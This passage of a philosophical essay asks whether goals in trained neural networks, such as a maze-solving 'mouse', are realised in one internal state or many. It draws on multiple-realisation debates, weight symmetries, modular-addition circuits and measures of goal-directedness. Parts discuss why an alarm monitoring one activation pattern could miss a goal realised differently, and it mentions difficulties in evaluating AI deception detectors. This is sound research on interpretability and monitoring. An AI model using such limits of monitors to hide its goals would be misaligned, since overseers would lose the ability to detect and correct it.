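But if any group of similar networks can be a population, a single broken network can be one too. There would then be no madmen, because every network would be typical of some population. Animals can be grouped by ancestry, without reference to pain, and so can some networks. When engineers further train copies of one trained network for different purposes, the copies descend from the same weights, so it is reasonable to treat them as a kind. Two networks trained from different random seeds share only a design.

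A researcher could also cheat by defining the kind as "networks in which g steers the mouse", which would make the identity true by definition. To avoid this, she has to be able to tell whether a network belongs to the kind before she checks which of its states plays the goal role.

Kinds can also become too narrow. Kim suspected that even a biological species is too broad, and allowed that one animal might change its structure type over time. Terence Horgan suggested that the organisation of a person's nervous system might give a mental state several realisations in that person at a single moment. If the mouse used g in bright mazes and h in dark ones, the kind would have to be "this network in bright mazes". If the kind is narrowed often enough, the identity covers only one network on one occasion, so it is effectively a token identity and no use for an alarm.

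### Jade

One could join the states with "or" and identify the goal with the whole list, rather than with a different state for each kind of network. As Kim's construction of D* showed, supervenience guarantees that some such list matches the goal exactly. Putnam wrote that a similar move "does not have to be taken seriously", but he didn't say why.

Block and Fodor did give reasons, one of which is that the same physical state may occur with different psychological states on different occasions. Suppose that a system has goal A if and only if it is in S₁ or S₂, and goal B if and only if it is in S₂ or S₃. Any system in S₂ then has both goals, even if S₂ in fact sometimes occurs with A alone and sometimes with B alone. This is a serious problem for a list of short activation patterns, since g's top-left values occur with an aim in the mouse and with none in the bird network. It isn't a problem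 for D*, whose entries are complete states that include all the weights.

Fodor objected that joining two laws with "or" doesn't always produce another law. He thought it was a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but he didn't think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

Kim used jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, to illustrate the problem with such combinations. If every piece of jade ever tested was green, but all of them turned out to be jadeite, we would have no reason to expect nephrite to be green. A kind is projectible if we can generalise from the cases we have examined to the ones we haven't, and jade seems not to be. If pain is a long list of unlike physical states, it should not be projectible either. Kim concluded that multiply realised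 kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this phrase in *Emergence Unscathed* and rejects the conclusion. Millikan also doubts that any single science could cover a functional kind whose members work in different ways.

Fodor answered in 1997 that pain differs from jade because generalisations about pain do seem to hold across physically different creatures. We have to find out whether a kind is projectible, and we can't infer that it isn't from the length of the list of its physical realisations. Fodor asked why unlike mechanisms would obey the same generalisations, putting the question as "So then, why is there anything except physics?", and admitted that he didn't know. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes him to be asking how the other sciences can have their own laws if physics is complete. Loewer thinks Fodor wavered over whether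 this independence from physics concerns only what we can know or the world itself.

For goals, part of the answer is that we only say a mouse is aiming at the cheese if it behaves in certain ways. Suppose we watch 50 networks that use g, and all of them find their way round walls they have never seen. This gives us some reason to expect the same of a network that uses h, provided we have other grounds for thinking it has the same goal. But if the 50 also get lost when someone adds a certain pattern of noise to the picture, we have little reason to expect that of the h network. Colin Klein similarly points out that most of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel doesn't apply to brittle glass. So "aims at the cheese" seems projectible for facts closely tied to the goal's role, and unreliable for others, including which activations an alarm should monitor. Even if an alarm for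 "g or h" worked on both known kinds of mouse, that would be no evidence that it works on a third.

### Does the role cause anything?

All these mice, whatever their algorithms, still share the role property, which is the property of being in some state or other that plays the goal role. Multiple realisation therefore can't refute the claim that the goal is identical to this property. Putnam's functional states are properties of roughly this sort.

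The usual worry about role properties is that they have nothing left to do. Kim pressed it in an argument that philosophers call the causal exclusion argument. For the mouse, it runs:

1. The values of g and of m (the vector that maps the walls) are enough to cause the mouse's next step.
2. The step doesn't have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it.
3. The role property is not identical to g or to m.
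4. Therefore, the role property doesn't cause the step.

Lewis made a similar complaint about the meat fried in one suburb or boiled in another, which led him to reserve the word "goal" for g. It also seems too easy to explain that the mouse went to the corner because it was in a state that makes mice go to the corner.

However, the exclusion argument seems to rule out g as a cause too. The voltages in the chip are also enough to cause the mouse's next step, and g isn't identical to any particular pattern of voltages, because the same network could run on other hardware. Anyone who thinks overwriting activations reveals causes has to reject the argument or explain why it applies to the role property and not to g.

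James Woodward's account of causation offers a way to reject it. On his view, a cause is something that makes a difference when someone intervenes on it. Suppose a researcher rewrites g in a new code and adjusts the later weights to read it. The mouse takes the same step. If she changes the destination, in either code, the mouse goes somewhere else. So the step depends on which place the network is set to reach, not on how the network encodes it. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who defend a modest identity theory, use Woodward's account to explain how psychologists and neuroscientists can both cite genuine causes. Danny Booth points out that functionalists can use it just as well.

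I find this reply convincing as a defence of explanations that mention goals.

The role doesn't give a researcher anything new to measure, though, since she can change a mouse's goal only by changing g, h, or whatever else plays the role in that mouse. She can use the role to decide what would count as finding the goal, but not to work out where in the network to look.

### Corkscrews

Other critics deny that systems with the same goal differ in any way that matters. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for multiple realisation depends on comparing brains in more detail than minds. Philosophers, they said, count an octopus and a person as being in the same psychological state because of a loose similarity, but treat small differences between their brains as differences in kind. Neuroscientists, by contrast, study the visual system of macaques to learn about human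 vision, which assumes that the two are alike. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that if we compare minds and brains at the same level of detail, we can again identify psychological states with brain states.

At a fine grain, g and the sheet of distances are different, but perhaps the goals are too, since one mouse is trying to be at a place and the other is trying to make a number smaller. At a coarse grain, both mice want the cheese, and both contain a state that varies with where they are going and steers them there. In the second mouse, that state is the position of the 0. But this coarse description of the state is little more than the goal role restated. Describing goals and states at the same grain supports identifying a goal with an internal state only if the shared state can also be described independently of that role, for example as a direction in activation space that we can match from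 one network to the other. Kenneth Aizawa adds that comparisons between species can be useful even if their brains realise some functions differently.

Shapiro posed a dilemma in 2000. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, and neither are a steel one and an aluminium one, because these differences don't affect how they remove corks. If two devices do differ in ways that affect how they remove corks, Shapiro thinks they are different kinds of device, and the only laws that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that both can remove corks.

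Aizawa answers that differences can compensate for one another. Suppose a unit in one network doubles a positive input and the next weight triples the result, while in another network the unit leaves the input unchanged and the next weight multiplies it by six. Every number affects the outcome, yet both networks produce the same one. Shapiro could reply that only the product matters, as with steel and aluminium, and for this small example he would probably be right. The other half of his dilemma is weaker for goals. The generalisation that a system will find its way round whatever obstacle we put in front of it could cover very different mechanisms, and it would not be dull to anyone worried about such systems.

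Polger and Shapiro later set out conditions for genuine multiple realisation. They require systems that are "differently the same", and not just different. Applied to two networks and a goal, the conditions are roughly these:

1. The networks have the same goal, and the evidence for this goes beyond their making the same moves.
2. The best account of their mechanisms puts the states that realise the goal in different kinds.
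3. The differences between those states are among the features that give each network the goal.
4. The differences are more than a reflection of some difference in the goal itself, or in how well each network pursues it.

The fourth condition excludes a famous experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected the ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Their brains therefore differed less from those of normal ferrets than it first appeared, and the remaining differences were accompanied by differences in sight.

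| How two mice differ | Is it multiple realisation of one goal? |
|---|---|
| The same units and connections, listed in a different order | No. The mechanism is the same (condition 2). |
| One detects walls by their colour, the other by their edges | No. This concerns the map, not the goal (condition 3). |
| One has a weaker goal signal and gives up on distant cheese | No. The internal difference goes with a difference in pursuit (condition 4). |
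| They make the same moves in training, but one goes for the yellow ball | No. They have different goals (condition 1). |
| One stores a destination, the other a sheet of distances, and they choose alike in new mazes | Probably, unless a coarser account puts both states in one kind. |

Even with these conditions, the verdict can depend on how finely we describe the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro argued in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are not a genuine example, but treated them as one in their 2016 book. The conditions also depend on how the relevant sciences classify things. Booth objects that scientists often leave the classification of mental states to philosophers or classify them by behaviour alone, a method Polger and Shapiro don't accept. This problem is bigger for networks, because there is no settled classification of their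 goals or mechanisms.

Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the fourth condition would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps a function going despite changes to its parts. Her objection matters in practice for networks. Suppose the mouse used to reach the cheese every time, and after someone deletes g it still gets there nine times out of ten by some other internal means. Polger and Shapiro could say that this is a slightly different ability, and therefore not a case of multiple realisation. But an alarm that monitors g would still miss nearly all the cases it was meant to detect.

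### Which identities survive

Merely possible cases are enough to refute the claim that a goal, wherever it occurs, is one particular vector of activations or one entry in a complete machine table. Whether they also refute the claim that a goal is a particular algorithm depends on whether the mouse with the sheet of distances has the same goal as the mouse with g. It seems to, by the standards people usually use to ascribe goals, and anyone who disagrees has to distinguish goals so finely that two systems will seldom share one.

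Token identity is compatible with different systems having the same goal, as Fodor always insisted. So is identifying the goal with the role property, but because any state that fills the role will do, this identity reveals little about what is inside a given network. The endless list D* still matches the goal in every possible case, but it is a poor basis for predictions about a system nobody has examined.

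An identity restricted to one network, such as "in this network, the goal is g", also survives, as long as the network doesn't switch to another state on some inputs. So does an identity restricted to a group of networks, such as all those that share an architecture and a training task. Imaginary mice aren't counterexamples to it, because it covers only networks that people train in that way. It is true only if those networks turn out to be sufficiently alike inside.

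## Do trained networks perform the same task by different internal means?

Two networks can differ in every weight and still work in the same way. Suppose a network has one input x, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w, adds a number b, and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight a and adds up the three products:

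f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + a₃ tanh(w₃x + b₃)

We can put the three terms in any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders without changing the sum. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the signs of w, b and a in any unit, and the minus signs cancel. Reversing or not reversing the signs in each of the three units gives 2³ = 8 combinations. So 6 × 8 = 48 settings of the weights compute the same function. For a layer of 256 such units, the number of equivalent settings is about 10⁵⁸⁴.

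*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that if two such networks have no redundant hidden units and compute the same function, they can differ only in the order and signs of their units. Redundant units allow many more differences, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. For example, if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, we can divide their total outgoing weight between them however we like without changing the function. Other kinds of unit have different symmetries, several of which appear in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged, so the network still computes the same function if we double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights.

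This variety isn't multiple realisation in any interesting sense. Nothing in the network depends on the order in which we list its units. Flipping a unit changes its activation from 0.7 to −0.7, but it also reverses the sign of the unit's outgoing weight, so the effect on the next layer is the same. Similarly, one bookkeeper might record a debt as −5 and another as 5 in a column headed "owed". The raw list of weights is too fine a description. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual remedy, a quotient space, which treats all the weight settings that these symmetries connect as a single item.

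Treating all networks that compute the same function as the same network would be a mistake, because it would rule out different internal means by definition. For the three tanh units, this choice makes no difference, since the function determines everything except the order of the units and the signs of their weights. Minimal networks of this kind therefore can't compute one function in two interestingly different ways, but larger and deeper networks may be able to.

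Even trivial differences between networks can cause trouble in practice. For example, an alarm attached to the second unit of one network will fail on a copy whose units have been reordered. But this is only a problem of matching up the units, and researchers have methods for that. Han and colleagues describe one called Git Re-Basin, which looks for a reordering that lines up one trained network's units with another's.

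### Reading a task off the weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the variety of possible weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved classifying points by which of two Gaussian clouds (dense in the middle and thinner further out) they came from, but the clouds had different centres and spreads in each task. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance.

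Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goals are not directly encoded". They think a goal can usually be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They admit the probes might be at fault, but think the failure of both kinds of probe points to a deeper reason.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A network's weights determine how it sorts every point. If the networks trained on the two tasks sort points differently, that difference is in the weights, and anyone can recover it by running each network on a few points. The networks may instead sort points the same way, perhaps because one dividing line suits both pairs of clouds, and then a probe has no difference to find.

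A probe could miss a real difference between tasks. The smallest linear network with a hidden unit computes y = awx. Suppose task A requires y = x and task B requires y = −x. Depending on the random starting point, training might solve task A with a = w = 1 or a = w = −1, and task B with a = 1 and w = −1 or the reverse. Each weight is then as likely to be positive in one task as in the other, and no weighted sum of the two weights separates the tasks. Their product does, because it is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to multiply the weights, but in a larger network it would have to learn many such products at once from at most 1,000 examples.

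Probes that take account of the symmetries do much better. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov et al., 2026) compares ways of classifying networks that have each learned to reproduce a single picture. When the pictures are handwritten digits, a method that reads the weights but allows for reordering, rescaling and sign flips identifies the digit 96.6% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The paper's own method, which feeds chosen inputs to the network and records the hidden activations, reaches 98.6%. For small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the two methods score only 38.8% and 58.0%. So what a network has learned can be read from its weights, but how accurately depends on the data and the method.

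None of these networks has anything very close to a goal. A network that separates two clouds gives one answer for each point and stops. It doesn't act on its surroundings, and it can't try another route when something is in the way. The networks that store pictures can't do these things either. A thermostat is closer to having a goal than any of them. These experiments are about whether someone can read a *task*, rather than a goal, off a network's weights.

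Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they warn that several algorithms could serve one goal, even within a single system, so a probe that works on one algorithm might miss another. To test this, we need networks that do the same thing in ways we can compare, but it is hard to establish that two networks do the same thing. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden units, that give the same outputs on all of them. It helps to choose a task with few enough possible inputs that we can check them all.

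### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is such a task. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. That gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add. A transformer's attention mechanism controls how it combines information from different parts of the input, here the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues gave some of the networks ordinary attention and fixed the attention in others so that it was the same for every input.

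In the networks they analysed most closely, each number a had become a point on a circle:

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of computing the sum from these points.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in such networks, adds the two angles. It uses the identities

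cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. This requires multiplying numbers that come from different inputs, which attention makes possible.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle:

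cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies along a line whose angle is half the sum, so the network has to double that angle. ReLU units can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1, and the clock algorithm gives them the same score. The midpoint between 12 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is in the same direction but only 0.26 of the way out, so the right answer gets a weaker score. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre and the algorithm that uses midpoints can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. A network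 can avoid this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found these signs of the pizza algorithm in a network with fixed attention. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. When they kept three circles, this network got 91.4% of sums right, while one with ordinary attention got all of them right. As the researchers moved from fixed to ordinary attention in small steps, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

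### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these two seemingly different ways of doing the task are both versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with circles. One of the circles in Zhong's pizza network had frequency 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than twice 59, numbers that differ by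 7 are next to each other on this circle. If the right answer is 20, the circle also gives high scores to 13 and 27, and fairly high ones to 6 and 34. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

The same network also had two other circles, with frequencies 3 and 44, where neighbouring numbers differ by 20 and by 4 respectively. If each circle scores candidates by the clock formula and all three count equally, the right answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 3. The wrong answer 27 scores 0.99 on the first circle but −0.62 and 0.19 on the others, for a total of 0.56. Together the circles single out the right answer, because no wrong answer scores high on all three. The highest total for any wrong answer is 1.94.

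McCracken and colleagues compare this template to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections one layer at a time. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, which produce different compiled code, but it's still breadth-first search. Similarly, clocks and pizzas both pick out approximate cosets and combine them. McCracken and colleagues found that they could replace the first-layer units of many different networks with idealised waves without reducing accuracy.

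So the number of realisations depends on the level at which we describe the networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) adds a further level, which is how widely a network spreads a computation across its units. The researchers varied the learning rule, which determines how training corrects each unit, in networks that added numbers modulo 31. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same kind of computation with circles. But standard training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in a layer, while a rule that equalised the size of the correction signals spread it over about 254.

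| What we compare | What we find among networks that do modular addition |
|---|---|
| Raw weights | Practically every network is different |
| Number of units in use | About 154 or 254 out of 256, depending on the learning rule |
| Frequencies of the circles | Different from one training run to another |
| Formula for the scores | Clock, pizza and others |
| Abstract template | One, in all the types of network McCracken and colleagues studied |
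| Answers | One |

Different levels of description are useful for predicting different things, so whether we find multiple realisation isn't simply up to us. The number of units in use helps predict what happens if some of them fail. Sager and colleagues found that the spread-out networks coped better with random deletions, although the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. The formula for the scores predicts which sums will go wrong if someone removes all but one circle. The template predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

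This last prediction matters because a vague enough description will fit any two mechanisms. "It works out the sum somehow" covers both clocks and pizzas, but it only restates the task. The template is more specific, because a network could get every answer right without following the logarithmic pattern, for example by memorising the 3,481 sums. The same test applies to the mouse that stores its destination in g and the one that labels each square with its distance from the cheese. A description that covers both identifies a shared mechanism only if it predicts more than that both mice reach the cheese.

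### How far do separate networks converge?

The two algorithms may be even closer than the template requires. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped each network's first-layer units by frequency. In both networks, two directions in activation space accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. They also trained hundreds of networks and compared where their units responded most strongly. Networks with fixed and ordinary attention differed by 0.024 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Both differed more, by 0.097 and 0.124, from a simpler network that adds the two numbers' vectors.

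Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. If so, the best-known example of two networks doing one task by different means rested partly on a mistake about what was inside them. But two networks that share a disc in the first layer can still differ in later layers. Zhong and colleagues had measured how independent the scores for right answers were of the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85, so the two networks do use the disc differently.

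When a network was given the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, its points lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. This shape needed four directions, two more than the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, and take this as evidence that all the networks use the same family of shapes. That seems reasonable, but a probe made for the disc would still need adjusting to work on the torus.

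The circle also seems to be common. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a two-dimensional circle. An established theory of how classifiers organise their outputs, however, predicts one dimension fewer than the number of classes, or 58 for addition modulo 59. One of the seven studies, by Zhong and colleagues, also contains some of the best evidence against convergence. Only 34.31% of its one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular arrangements by the study's criterion, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the rest may have had imperfect circles, but others had lines or three-dimensional curves.

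Even among networks that use circles, the frequencies vary with the random seed. A probe that reads the frequency-17 circle in one network may not work on the next, which may have no such circle. McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers so that every circle has frequency 1, after which units from different networks look much the same. A type identity restricted to these networks could therefore refer to "a circle of some frequency", but a researcher would have to find the frequency in each network.

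The evidence is thinner outside small networks trained on arithmetic. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This shows convergence between tasks within one network rather than between networks. It also suggests that the task alone doesn't determine the mechanism, since there is no obvious reason why a network trained only to add months would use base 10. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain.

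Even if networks learned the same representations, they could have different goals. In the maze experiments with coloured objects, two agents trained with different random seeds could differ in whether they preferred colour or shape, though presumably each could detect both features.

### Learning chess by watching

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that the existence of several mechanisms for one task is no reason to dismiss the study of any particular one. They think that dismissing it confuses two kinds of autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state or other implementation. Methodological autonomy means that people can and should study the mind without studying its implementation. McGrath and Russin think that multiple realisability, given some plausible further premises,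 supports ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy.

They use chess as an example. People can play it with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn isn't the same as having any particular shape. Someone who knows the rules can study strategy without looking at how the pieces are made, but someone working out the rules by watching can learn a lot from the pieces. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, they probably move the same way. This clue is useful when it is present, even though it might be missing when people play with coconuts.

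Anyone studying a trained network starts without knowing the rules it follows. Researchers already knew everything about the task when they found the pizza algorithm, but they still had to examine a particular mechanism to find it. McCracken and colleagues could then look for what the clock and pizza algorithms had in common only because other people had studied each of them in detail.

McGrath and Russin use the distinction to answer two opposing arguments. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, so psychologists could learn little from them. McGrath and Russin reply that "not all implementation is 'mere'". Studying a network that implements some grammatical structure may show that the structure differs from what linguists expected. Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realisation would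 make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology and that, because neuroscience is plainly relevant, mental states are not multiply realised. McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realisation would make neuroscience irrelevant, so they can accept that neuroscience is useful without giving up multiple realisation.

They also think that neural networks create a new difficulty for Bechtel and Mundale. It may be reasonable to say that a person and a macaque share a brain area despite their anatomical differences. But if an artificial network can have the same brain area too, "brain area" means whatever performs a certain function, which concedes the point to functionalists.

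Deep learning matters to the multiple realisation thesis because it may turn a thought experiment into something engineers build. McGrath and Russin call neural networks the most plausible artificial realisations of human cognitive abilities so far, but say that it would take more technical and philosophical work to show that any particular network shares one of these abilities. Comparing two artificial networks avoids some of that difficulty, since researchers can inspect both completely and give them identical inputs.

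Their argument shows only that mechanisms can be informative. Some networks may be more like the coconuts. But even if a researcher's knowledge of g doesn't carry over to the next mouse, she will know which experiments revealed the first mouse's goal and can repeat them on the second.

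## Does having a goal depend on more than what is inside the system?

Suppose an engineer copies the maze network's weights into two robots in different buildings. The yellow blocks on the floor are cheese in one building and wax in the other. When the robots' cameras take the same picture, the two networks have the same activations, including g. If one robot's goal is to get cheese and the other's is to get wax, then having the goal of getting cheese can't be the same property as being in some internal state, however much of the network that state includes.

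The robots illustrate externalism, the view that what a goal is about depends partly on a system's surroundings or history. Other philosophers think that whether a system has a goal depends on how it behaves, regardless of what is inside it. Others have argued that neural networks don't contain the kind of separate states that goals would have to be.

### Goals as good explanations

The view about behaviour is called interpretationism, and its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald formulate it as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and its tractability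 (whether those predictions are easy to work out).

If we say that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she'll go to a café, that she'll stop after a few cups and that she may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall.

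On this view, two mice both have the goal of getting cheese if wanting cheese explains what they do, even if one stores its destination in g and the other uses a sheet of distances. Lederman and Mahowald count this in the view's favor, since people correctly ascribed desires to one another for thousands of years while holding false theories of biology.

### A score for the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) made Dennett's idea quantitative. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. They count a system's choices as goal-directed towards that function to the extent that we can predict those choices by supposing the system is trying to maximise it.

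In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese on its left or its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out how a mouse that wanted the cheese would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice this gives P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.
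2. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives P(towards) = 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability this model gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same figure for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the cheese predicts the mouse's moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such scores, but they leave it out for simplicity.

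We can use this measure to ask whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things. Suppose it always goes to whatever is yellow.

| The mazes | Score for "get cheese" | Score for "get something yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese on one side, nothing on the other | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| White cheese on one side, a yellow ball on the other | 0.69 (−0.69 with the sign) | 0.69 |
| An equal mixture of both | 0 | 0.69 |

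The mixture separates the two goals because no single β can predict the behavior of a mouse that always goes to the cheese in half of the mazes and never in the other half. So a mouse's score for a given goal depends on the range of mazes as well as on the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that when there is no cheese in the maze, the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about, because every route is equally good. They acknowledge MacDermott and colleagues' earlier proof that the score is always zero if a system's choices can't affect the utility, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie.

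A tie at zero seems a reasonable summary of what anyone could learn by watching a mouse in an empty maze. It would be a bad account of what the mouse wants, though, since a mouse doesn't stop wanting cheese when someone takes the cheese away. An interpretationist can answer that the mouse has the goal because of what it would do in other mazes. But even in the empty maze, something has to make it true that the mouse would go to cheese if there were any, and the obvious candidate is its weights. The interpretationist can accept this and still deny that those weights are the goal, since quite different weights could have given the mouse the same disposition.

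Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals can be described more or less finely. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or to eat this piece now rather than later. An experimenter can settle some of these questions, for example by swapping the cheese to see whether the mouse chases the replacement. But it is always possible to add another condition to the goal, and the experimenter would then have to distinguish the new goal from the old one. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a system fits somebody's model of it.

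That conclusion seems too strong. The score depends on which outcomes and mazes the experimenter chooses, but once she has chosen them, she doesn't decide whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people who look inside networks have the same problem. A researcher who has found g still has to work out whether it tracks cheese, this piece of cheese or anything yellow.

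### A mouse that looks up its moves

A more serious problem for interpretationism is that it seems to ascribe goals too freely. Suppose the maze is small enough for an engineer to run the mouse's network on every possible picture and record each move in a table. She then builds a second mouse that only looks up its moves in the table. The two mice behave identically in every maze.

Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, has beliefs and desires, because treating it as a lookup table explains its behaviour more accurately and predicts more of its mistakes. But the second mouse makes no mistakes that the first doesn't. If wanting cheese explains the first mouse's behaviour well, it seems to explain the second's equally well, so by their criteria both mice should have the goal.

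Anyone who thinks a goal has to be an internal cause of behaviour will disagree, because the table has a separate entry for each picture and no state that recurs across pictures and steers the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard trace the dispute to two conceptions of a reason for acting. Many philosophers of action treat a reason as a state inside the agent that causes its actions, while Dennett treats it as the best explanation somebody could give of those actions.

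The two mice are equally good at getting the cheese, but a researcher would learn different things by examining their internals. She could send the first mouse somewhere else in any maze by overwriting g, but she would have to rewrite the second mouse's table entry by entry to redirect it.

Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better interpretability to undermine the case for ascribing attitudes to language models, just as neuroscience doesn't show that people lack beliefs. That may be right about whether a model has goals at all, but interpretability could still help settle which goals it has. The behaviour seen so far often fits several, as it did when all the cheese was yellow. An interpretationist thinks the answer also depends on behaviour nobody has seen, and a network's internal states are evidence about that behaviour. Chalmers points out that Davidson allowed an interpreter to use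 only behavioural facts, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. For AI systems, Chalmers suggests using the computational facts, such as weights and activations, along with relevant facts about the environment. An interpretationist could therefore have good reason to study g without thinking that g is the goal.

Language models are harder to interpret than animals, which we can usually assume want to eat, escape, fight or mate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have no such list for language models, and that in a pure conversation there's little difference between what a model does and what it says. If the model contradicts itself, it has taken no other action that would show which statement it believes.

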